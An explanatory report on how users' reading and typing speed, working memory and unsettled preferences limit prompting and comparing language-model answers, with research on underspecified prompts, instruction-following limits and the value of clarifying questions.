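# How users' cognitive limits affect telling an AI model what to do and reading several of its answers

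## The human limits that matter when people use language models

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of writing to continue text. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use this ability to reply to requests that people type. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to tell it what to do. Users need time and effort to explain what they want, and then to read the reply and judge whether it is good enough. Models have become much faster and more capable, but people still read and type at about the same speed as before. Much of the best evidence on what users can manage is older than the models.

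### From a prompt to a single answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a different answer each time.

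The number of possible answers to a request is enormous. Even if only one token in ten had two equally likely options and the rest were fixed, a 500-token answer would have 2^50 versions, or about a thousand trillion. Most would differ only in wording, but some would differ in ways a user would care about, such as a different route for a trip or a different reading of an ambiguous request. Candidate outputs are several answers to the same request that someone will choose from or combine.

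Users normally see one answer, partly because of how developers train the models. After a model has learned to continue text, developers use preference training to adjust it towards responses that people prefer, or that a model of people's ratings scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early method. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then trained a reward model to predict the rankings. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is about 73 percent when A scores one point higher. The team then adjusted the language model to raise the average score of its answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

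Developers have since changed many of the details, but the usual objective still scores answers one at a time, so a set of five answers scores no higher if each takes a different approach. The result is a single-answer model, which returns the response people are expected to rate best. Product design also favors single answers, since a phone screen barely holds one long reply and each additional answer requires more computing from the provider. In effect, the contractors compared answers in advance for users who may not share their tastes.

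Three human limits make it harder for users to benefit from seeing more of a model's candidate answers. People may lack the time to read the answers. Even with enough time, they may be unable to keep the answers in mind together. Even if they can do both, they may not know which answer they want. These limits are often grouped together as "information overload".

### Time to read and time to type

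*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives the best estimate of reading speed. It pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults reading English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The older textbook figure of 300 was too high, partly because it relied on small groups of strong readers; one influential table seems to have come from ten MIT undergraduates. People reading English as a second language are slower.

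At about 240 words a minute, a person takes 100 seconds to read a 400-word answer and about 17 minutes to read ten. Readers within the normal range of speeds take between 13 and 23 minutes to read all ten. At 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a hosted model, a 400-word answer takes five or six seconds to generate, and the provider can generate all ten in parallel. A model that reasons at length before answering takes longer, but the reading time doesn't change.

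People can read faster when they want less from a text. Brysbaert reviews estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, who put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and reading to pass a test on the material at 200. Carver's estimate for ordinary reading was the inflated 300, so his other figures should be treated with some caution too. If they are right, a user could skim ten answers in nine minutes or study them in twenty.

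Typing is much slower than reading. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded 168,960 volunteers copying 15 sentences each. They averaged 52 words a minute (standard deviation 20); the slowest tenth typed below about 26 and the fastest tenth above 78. Typing researchers count every five characters, including spaces, as a word. At six characters for an ordinary word and its space, the average is about 43 real words a minute, less than a fifth of reading speed. A 100-word prompt therefore takes about 2 minutes 20 seconds to type and 25 seconds to read. On phones, people typing with both thumbs average 38 words a minute, according to Discover's *Young People on Cellphones Are Catching Up*.

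Even these figures make prompt writing look faster than it is. The volunteers came from the users of a typing-test website, 72 percent of them had taken a typing course, and they were copying sentences they had just read. In *Patterns of Entry and Correction in Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition Systems*, Karat, Halverson and colleagues (1999) found that a small group of computer users copied text at about 33 words a minute but composed it at about 19. If the same ratio holds today, the 100-word prompt takes around four minutes. Dictation would be faster, since audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, but the user would still have to know what to say.

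### The estimate of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. This estimate often comes up in discussions of people and AI.

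Their leading example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Counting the keys on the keyboard would overstate the information in each keystroke, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the information in English text at about one bit per character. Two words a second, times five characters, times one bit, gives 10 bits per second. (The average volunteer in the study by Dhakal and colleagues would come out at 4.3.)

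Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers don't explain the limit of about 10 bits per second, using the example of a competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded. He inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes, and the arrangement of a cube holds 65 bits, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second with no need for fast hands. Their other cases vary more. People memorise binary digits at about 5 bits per second, memorise a shuffled deck of cards at 18, and recognise objects at between 30 and 50. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated only 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that selects what to process. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore only an order of magnitude.

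The main published criticism is that the estimate leaves out unconscious signals. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski then published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites it as an example of resistance to the claim. But Sauerbrei had told the newspaper that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Writing prompts and judging answers are conscious tasks, so this objection does little to weaken the estimate for people using chat models.

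Applying the figure of 10 bits per second to text overestimates reading time. A 400-word answer has about 2,400 characters, or about 2,400 bits at Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, so it would take four minutes to read at 10 bits per second. People take 100 seconds. Zheng and Meister themselves list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, and Brysbaert's average reading speed works out to 24. Words per minute is a better measure for estimating how long an answer takes to read.

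The figure of 10 bits per second underestimates how long it takes to choose between answers. Picking one of ten equally likely candidates conveys log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which takes a third of a second at that rate. But the user spends the 17 minutes finding out which answer to pick, and the bits in the final choice don't measure that time.

Users can convey complex wishes even through a slow channel. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one item among a million. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, adds that a short sentence can convey a lot when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation, because the words only have to point to what both already know. A six-word prompt can be enough if the model has the user's draft, but far too little otherwise.

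### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory is the small store where people keep information while they use it. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* made its limits famous, but the paper grouped two different findings under one number. The first is that people can tell only a handful of levels apart when asked to identify single stimuli, such as tones of different pitch. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* puts the average capacity at around 2.5 bits, or about six levels. The second is that people can repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard.

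Miller also observed that the items in memory are chunks, units that a person already treats as one thing. The letters F, B and I are three chunks to a child and one to most American adults. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing the items or grouping them into larger chunks. He found a capacity of about four chunks, with most estimates between three and five. Miller's higher number had included help from rehearsal and grouping.

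Readers reduce a 400-word answer to a gist such as "the cheap plan, by train", which takes up one chunk of working memory. Difficulty starts when the details matter, since three travel plans that differ in price, duration, comfort and risk give the reader twelve facts to weigh. People manage this by taking notes, or by keeping the best plan so far and comparing each new one with it. For ten plans, the second method takes nine comparisons, with only two plans in mind at a time. But readers lose detail this way, and by the seventh plan, few could say why they rejected the second without going back to it. Whether more options also make people choose worse or give up altogether, an effect known as choice overload, is a separate question.

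Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory and attention. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about the task they just did. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate the task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed they felt), performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times people chose it, and the score is the weighted sum of the ratings divided by 15. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average of the ratings.

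The questionnaire is easy to administer, and studies of chat interfaces often use it, but its total score can mislead because it combines time pressure with mental demand. Two interfaces can earn the same total for different reasons, so the separate scales are more informative. The questionnaire also measures how hard the work felt, so a user who gave up comparing answers and took the first one may report a low load.

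### Knowing what one wants

A user writing a prompt from scratch has to recall every requirement, while a user reading a draft only has to recognize what is wrong with it. People can recognize far more than they can recall. When Bennet Murdock (1962) read people lists of 40 words, they could write down about eight. Roger Shepard (1967) had people go through 540 words, then showed them pairs of one old word and one new. They picked the old word about nine times in ten, which means they recognized more than 400 of the words even after correcting for lucky guesses. Software designers applied this lesson decades ago when they replaced typed commands with menus.

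Applying these experiments to judging AI answers relies partly on analogy. Shepard's participants had to say whether they had seen a word before, whereas users have to judge whether an answer is good. A user may recognise at once that a letter sounds too stiff but miss a wrong date in the same paragraph, because noticing the error requires knowledge the user may not have.

To recognise what they want, people must also have settled on it, and often they haven't, or not completely. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Of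 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one over it. Which bet they preferred depended on whether they were choosing between the bets or pricing them.

Seeing options together can have a similar effect. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people to price second-hand music dictionaries. Those who saw only a dictionary with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover offered $24 on average, and those who saw only one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover offered $20. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. It is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without something to compare it with, and the same may be true of the quality of an AI model's summary or business plan. Less relevant things, such as waiting time, can also affect how people judge AI answers. In the *Worth the Wait*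 (2026) experiment, people who waited 2 seconds for answers rated them as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did.

These results show that people construct part of a preference while they choose, but not that they have no preferences beforehand. Lichtenstein and Slovic picked bets of nearly equal value, where a small influence could change the choice, and users don't need to compare replies to reject one in a language they can't read. Itamar Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that the experiments have led researchers to neglect stable dispositions that people discover only when they try something. Whether users construct a preference or discover it, they may be unable to put it in a prompt before seeing an answer.

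People who use language models can be limited by time, by memory, or by not knowing what they want, and easing one limit doesn't necessarily ease the others. Suppose someone asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement and gets ten drafts. With a free afternoon, they have time to read them all, but by the sixth they will have forgotten which one had the good story about the office move. Notes in the margin would solve that, but they may still not know whether they want the speech to be funny. Cutting every draft to 100 words would save them more than twelve minutes of reading but wouldn't help them decide. A traveller who needs a train that arrives before noon and costs under €80 is limited only by time, because they know what they want and can check each answer against two conditions.

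## Writing instructions: what users leave out and whether detail helps

Most prompts are short. *PromptPrint* (2026) reports a median of 98 characters, about 16 words, across 20,680 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Customers writing to a company's AI service agent typed a median of 19 words, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). WildChat users who asked for stories wrote more, with a median of 114 words in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), although that count excludes every prompt under 20 words. At the composing speed estimated earlier, about 25 words a minute, a 16-word prompt takes about 40 seconds to write and a 114-word prompt takes more than four minutes.

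Companies sometimes test their agents on customers simulated by a language model. These tests can fail to show how little real people write. The simulated customers in *Screen Before You Serve* wrote a median of 111 words.

A short prompt is a problem only if it is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information a good answer depends on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. It usually does little harm between people who share a context, but a model that lacks the context will usually answer anyway.

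### From a goal to a prompt

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, describe what users have to do before they can write a good prompt. In their example, someone types "Write a toast for Taylor". Any current model can write a toast from that, but the user may have wanted a heartwarming five-minute speech for a best friend's retirement, with a joke and a good wish for the golf course. To ask for that speech, the user first has to imagine it in some detail. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between the user's first idea and a prompt that would produce a good result, and the paper divides it into three parts.

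Users face the capability gap when they don't know what the task should be, or how to set it up so that the model can do it. Someone who asks a model for a one-page summary of a two-page text has to decide beforehand what the summary should keep, while a human writer would work that out while writing. People also find it hard to describe tasks they do without thinking, such as making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

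The instruction gap occurs when a user doesn't know how to word the request. The user may ask for the toast to be "punchy", or tell the model to act as a best friend, without knowing how either phrase will affect the answer.

Users face the intentionality gap when they don't know what to expect from the output. A user who asks for a toast without having thought about what it should contain has nothing to compare the draft with, and can't easily tell whether the model could do better.

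Users often skip this planning because it takes effort and a one-line prompt may get an adequate toast. But they may then settle on the first draft and polish it when a quite different speech would have suited them better. Subramonyam and colleagues base their account on older psychology research and an analysis of existing interfaces, so it doesn't show how often each gap causes problems.

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reported similar problems in an earlier experiment, in which people without AI expertise designed prompts for a chatbot. The participants tried changes as they thought of them, with little systematic testing, and drew broad conclusions from single successes or failures. They also expected the model to take instructions as a person would. Models have become better at doing so since 2023, so the instruction gap has probably narrowed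 more than the other two.

### What missing details cost

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing details hurt long research tasks. It studied deep research agents, which are language models that run their own web searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. Vague requests to these agents can waste a lot of the user's time, because the user may discover the problem only after reading the whole report.

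The team began with real queries. Over two weeks, three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, put questions from their own work to an agent named DR Tulu. When an answer fell short, they rewrote the question and submitted it as a new query, and they kept going until an answer satisfied them. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 of the pairs, the final query contained information that was missing from the first:

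- 45 percent of the 176 first queries lacked scope, such as a time period, place or population.
- 37 percent lacked terminology, meaning precise technical terms or names.
- 33 percent lacked preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer.

About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

The team then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and two of the researchers checked the rewritten questions by hand. To test whether the method produced realistic queries, the team also applied it to the users' final queries and asked another model to tell the results from the users' real first queries. That model was right 58 percent of the time in one run and 54 percent in another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

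Three agents answered both the complete and the rewritten questions. Two were fairly small models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and the third was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the need expressed in the complete question.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Terms obscured | All details removed |
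|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.308 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.377 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.258 |
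| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.259 |

Scores fell by between a quarter and two-thirds when all the details were removed. Most of the three researchers' first queries lacked only one type of detail, so the middle columns are closer to ordinary use. On ResearchQA, average scores were about a fifth to a quarter lower without the scope, and slightly more than a quarter lower without the technical terms. The losses on ScholarQA-Bench were smaller, and four of the six could be due to chance.

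Removing preferences seemed to matter less, since only four of nine comparisons showed a statistically reliable loss. But only 27 of the ResearchQA questions stated a preference, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect there. Scores based mainly on content may also miss much of what a user dislikes about an answer's layout or length.

How far the score fell depended on whether the missing detail changed the subject. One question asked about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Replacing the name of a species with "a fungus" cut another answer's score from 0.75 to 0.25. But dropping "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease made no difference, because the answer covered severe cases anyway.

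Readers could not have spotted the problem from the citations, which were about as accurate with or without the question's details. For DR Tulu, 50 percent of the cited documents supported the claims attached to them when the question was complete, and 51 percent did when all its details were removed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 71 and 69 percent. A user could check every source in the lung-bleeding report and find no errors, even though the report was on the wrong subject.

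The agents mostly filled the gaps themselves. When all the details were missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi asked the user for clarification in 2 percent of cases or fewer, and GPT-5.4 did so in 13 to 18 percent. Usually the agents showed no sign of having noticed the gaps. With details missing, fewer of their search words came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor any document found so far, which suggests that the agents relied on assumptions learned in training. Sometimes an agent stated its assumption and carried on, but those answers tended to lose more than the answers of agents that showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents did this mainly when a question was especially vague.

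Three early-career researchers are a very narrow sample of users, and they shared only the conversations in which the first answer had disappointed them, so the 176 pairs don't show how often first queries are inadequate. The pairs also don't show that the researchers could have written the final query at the start. Some may have picked up a technical term from the first report, or realised only after reading it that they cared about one country rather than the whole world.

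### Whether more detail solves the problem

*How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of work on prompting, concludes that detailed specifications and suitable constraints can significantly improve a model's output. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much added detail helps. They wrote 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, and the team checked the answers against all 20.

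Models met a requirement 22.6 percent less often, on average, when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1 percent of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7 percent. It was 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

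Stating every requirement in the prompt made models less likely to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one stated. When a prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0 percent of the time on average, and the smaller Llama 3.3 did so 79.7 percent of the time. At GPT-4o's rate, an answer meets about 16 of the 19 requirements. If failures were independent, fewer than one answer in twenty would meet them all.

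These figures give a rough rule for when a requirement is worth adding. The rate at which GPT-4o met each requirement fell by about 14 percentage points as the number of requirements rose from 1 to 19, or 0.76 points for every requirement added. If a prompt already states ten equally important requirements, an eleventh lowers the rates for the other ten by a combined 7.6 points or so, and the model will meet the new one about 91 percent of the time. The eleventh is therefore worth stating if the model would otherwise meet it less than about 83 percent of the time. By this rule, it is probably worth asking for a weather warning but not for an opening summary.

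The team's attempts to improve the prompts automatically produced results consistent with this. A tool from OpenAI expanded the travel prompts from an average of 299 tokens to 1,233, but the score barely changed, going from 0.803 to 0.798. Another method, which searched for the best subset of requirements to state, shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent and raised scores by an average of 3.8 percent across the three tasks.

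The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones can follow more instructions at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as including one word, avoiding another or ending with a set sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94 percent of its essays with 10 rules, 75 percent with 20, 24 percent with 40 and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better, with 31 percent at 40 rules and 2 percent at 80. Presenting the rules as a list, a table or plain prose made no consistent difference, though Gemini did much worse with tables and prose once there were 40 rules or more.

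Obeying every rule is a strict standard. If rules fail independently, a model that wrote perfect essays 24 percent of the time with 40 rules obeyed each rule about 96.5 percent of the time. One failure in 29 may be acceptable for a product description but not for safety rules. Eliav tested mid-sized and small models, and the strongest models can probably follow more rules. Results look better when each rule is measured separately, even for an old, small model. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o mini can apply 37 or 38 simple word-replacement rules with 95 percent accuracy.

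Few chat users write 40 rules. The agent instructions collected in *AGENTIF* (2025) averaged 1,723 words but contained only about 12 constraints each. Models at the time rarely followed the longest of these perfectly. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also found a decline even with short lists, as Llama 3.3 followed 88 percent of its instructions when it had two and 66 percent when it had ten. A current model given a dozen clear rules will usually follow nearly all of them, so for most people, writing down the right instructions matters more than how many a model can follow.

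### When a detailed specification pays

Detailed prompts are easiest to justify when people reuse them. If a 100-word instruction takes four minutes to write and is used for 50 requests, the writing time averages about five seconds per request. Reuse is common. In the version of WildChat that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined, 39 percent of conversations opened with a 500-character passage shared by at least 100 conversations. One popular template turns a short idea into a prompt for the image generator Midjourney. Some of this reuse probably comes from software sending the same text repeatedly, since another template sets up a chatbot for a gaming group.

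Coding agents, which write and edit a program's files themselves, are another good case because a developer can write down the project's rules once and check many of the results by running the program. Yang and colleagues tried their methods on a prompt for building websites that users of the coding tool Cursor had shared. The original had 431 tokens and scored 0.441. A version with only 121 tokens scored 0.474, but longer versions did better. OpenAI's tool produced one with 1,158 tokens that scored 0.504, and the best version had 654 tokens and scored 0.535.

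Experts have an advantage too, because they know which details matter. A doctor asking about tranexamic acid would probably say what kind of bleeding they had in mind, and a mycologist asking about a fungus would name it.

The main difficulty in this case is foreseeing what will matter. A reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests a travel assistant on domestic trips will never notice that it's missing. Even practised writers choose badly what to include. Yang and colleagues collected requirements from prompts that developers had already published and found that models met 65.2 percent of them without being told.

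People who reuse a prompt can improve it by adding instructions when they notice failures, but someone asking for a single retirement toast doesn't get that practice. Reusable prompts also need maintenance because the model changes. After one update to GPT-4o, its answers became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt hadn't asked for that. Across the updates in the study, large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A developer might therefore ask for something the model already does, in case the next version stops doing it.

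### Failures of effort, of knowledge and of the model

Some prompts are vague because the user didn't think more detail was worth the effort. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people used an AI assistant for help with software. Only two broke the task into steps, as prompting guidelines recommend, and got the output they wanted. Participants called the guidelines "not necessary" because rewording their own prompts was faster.

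A short prompt may save time if it works by the second attempt. Writing a 16-word prompt and reading a 400-word answer takes about 2 minutes 20 seconds, so two rounds take 4 minutes 40 seconds. One round with a 100-word prompt takes 5 minutes 40 seconds. But when the answer is a 3,000-word research report, which takes more than 12 minutes to read, two rounds with the short prompt take about 26 minutes, while one with the longer prompt takes less than 17.

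Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that products encourage the quick approach, because a single text box encourages a single request and subscribers pay nothing extra for another prompt. As a result, users make requests before working out what they want, and the model carries them out as if they were complete. The paper calls these failures "Fantasia interactions", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom that keeps fetching water until the room floods. Besides the preference for quick action, it lists two human causes that more effort alone won't fix. People have a poor idea of how the model could help, so they either expect it to guess their goals or give it only generic commands. They also sense much of what they want but can't easily say it, so someone who is burnt out, for example, may ask for advice on being more productive.

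Beginners' coding prompts are a clearer case of missing knowledge. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues studied 120 beginners at three institutions in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024). The students struggled to write and edit prompts even for problems at their own level, and even when the system told them whether the resulting code was correct. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) attributes such failures more to information missing from students' prompts than to poor technical vocabulary. Advice on wording would therefore help these students little. Terminology did affect the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested, but the missing term was often itself the missing information.

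Other failures come from the model rather than the prompt, as when a user states 40 rules and the model follows only 38, or when an update changes behavior that users relied on. When a research agent answers a vague question without asking what the user meant, the user and the developers share responsibility, because the user left something out and the developers trained the agent to go ahead anyway.

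In practice, these causes often occur together. *Should I Give Up Now?* (Tie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 92 failures among 21 students and 5 professional developers who were building part of a web application with ChatGPT. Some failures arose because participants had skimmed the material and left out details, and others because the model did not follow instructions or gave answers that did not match the user's knowledge. Seventeen of the 26 participants gave up on ChatGPT. The professionals had much the same problems as the students, though people with more coding experience were less likely to give up. When the team repeated the study with GPT-5.1, it was better at producing some code in one attempt, but the same kinds of failure appeared in tasks with several steps.

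Users seem to have much less trouble in everyday conversations. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,058 people using 20 models for tasks they chose themselves. Only 2.9 percent of the users' messages were second attempts at a request, while 57 percent built on what had come before. Many people seem to start with a vague request and add details as they go, which takes little time when they can read each answer in a minute or two.

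But the count of second attempts misses some dissatisfaction. The participants also wrote private notes on what they were thinking, and leading models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation. One inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. In a private note, the traveller called it generic and complained that it overlooked the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown.

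## Asking the user questions before answering

The research agent that wrote about bleeding in the lungs could have asked what kind of bleeding the user meant. Answering would have taken the user a few seconds and prevented a long report on the wrong subject. But a model that asked about every gap in a request would be tiresome to use. Designers need a way to tell which questions are worth the user's time.

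### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists have had a measure for this since the 1960s, called the value of information. It is the best outcome the model can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best outcome it can expect now. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

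Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is the model's output and U(y) is how good y is for the user. The first term averages over the answers the user might give, because the user hasn't answered yet.

Suppose a request has three possible readings, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reply scores 1 if it fits the reading the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. A model that replies at once should choose the first reading, which gives an expected score of 0.5. Asking a question that reveals the intended reading raises the expected score to 1, a gain of 0.5.

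If a request has three possible readings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a question that identifies the right one raises the chance of a correct reply from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 0.5. A question that only separates the first reading from the other two is worth less. Half the time, the user confirms the first reading and the reply is correct. Otherwise, the model picks the likelier of the remaining two, which is right 60 percent of the time (0.3 divided by 0.5). The chance of a correct reply is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the question is worth 0.3. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, even a question that identifies the right reading is worth only 0.1, because the model would probably have been right without asking.

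The model should ask only if this value exceeds the user's effort in answering, and for everyday requests both can be measured in time. At the speeds given earlier, a user takes about 4 seconds to read a 15-word question and 24 seconds to write a ten-word answer, or 28 seconds in total. If the model guesses wrong instead, the user loses 140 seconds, 100 reading a 400-word reply and 40 writing a correction. In the first case, a question that settles the matter saves 70 seconds on average (0.5 × 140), so it is worth asking. In the second case it saves only 14 seconds, so the model should answer without asking.

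The time a question takes and the time a wrong guess wastes both vary. If the user can tap an option instead of typing an answer, the question might take 6 seconds instead of 28, and it is worth asking even when the model's guess has a 90 percent chance of being right. If the reply is a 3,000-word report, a wrong guess wastes about 13 minutes, so even a question that needs a typed answer saves time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above about 4 percent.

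Many systems use a simpler method and ask whichever question would most reduce the model's uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that this ignores whether the answer would change what the model does. In the earlier skin disease question, for instance, asking about severity would not have changed the report. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The model could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the second question matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

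### What happens when models apply the rule

A language model can estimate the value of a question by listing what the user might mean, giving each possibility a probability, and simulating the answers. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their method asked a question only if its estimated value exceeded a fixed penalty for each question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

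The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In one test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it lost, 1.38 to 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. With correct probabilities, the method can't do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn by asking. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. They also used the same penalty for every question, although users surely find the tenth question more annoying than the first.

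Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method also accounts for users being able to correct a reply after seeing it. A correction gives the model much the same information as an answer to a question, but the user has to write one only if the model guessed wrong. When simulated users could correct replies, the method asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods tested asked more questions.

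Corrections are a poor substitute for asking questions first when the model's action can't be undone, such as booking a non-refundable flight. They also depend on the user noticing the mistake.

In a second test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had agents cook in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Their method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking did about 6 points worse than their method, so asking more questions didn't make up for asking poor ones.

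Giving a model more time to think doesn't seem to make it ask more clarifying questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort on ambiguous questions, it asked for very few clarifications. They suggest that it used the extra effort to improve its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

Telling a model how available the user is can change how often it asks questions. In *LHAW* (2026), agents on long tasks asked more when their instructions described a supervisor sitting beside them, waiting to help, than when they described an executive whose time was costly. The agents scored 64.9 percent with the supervisor and 56 percent with the executive, but gained less from each question with the supervisor. A product could let users set their own availability, since someone who starts a task and goes to lunch doesn't want to return to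 an unanswered question.

### Training a model to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model by hiding information from it and rewarding it for recovering it. They used image generation, where requests always leave out details.

The researchers started with long descriptions of photographs, written by people. A language model split each description into at least 20 details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each. The software then hid 1 to 15 details, favouring important ones, and a model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. One request described a yellow caution sign and two birds on a light pole but left out that the sign showed a black horse and buggy.

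The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and it saw only the request. It asked one question for each hidden detail. Another language model played the user. It had the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a new description, and a judge model ran the checks on it. The reward was the share of hidden details that the new description contained.

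The assistant tried each request 32 times. The team then adjusted it to make text from better-than-average attempts more likely and text from worse attempts less likely. Details that the assistant could guess from the request tended to appear in most of the 32 attempts, so guessing them did little to raise an attempt above the average, and the assistant had to ask questions to do better.

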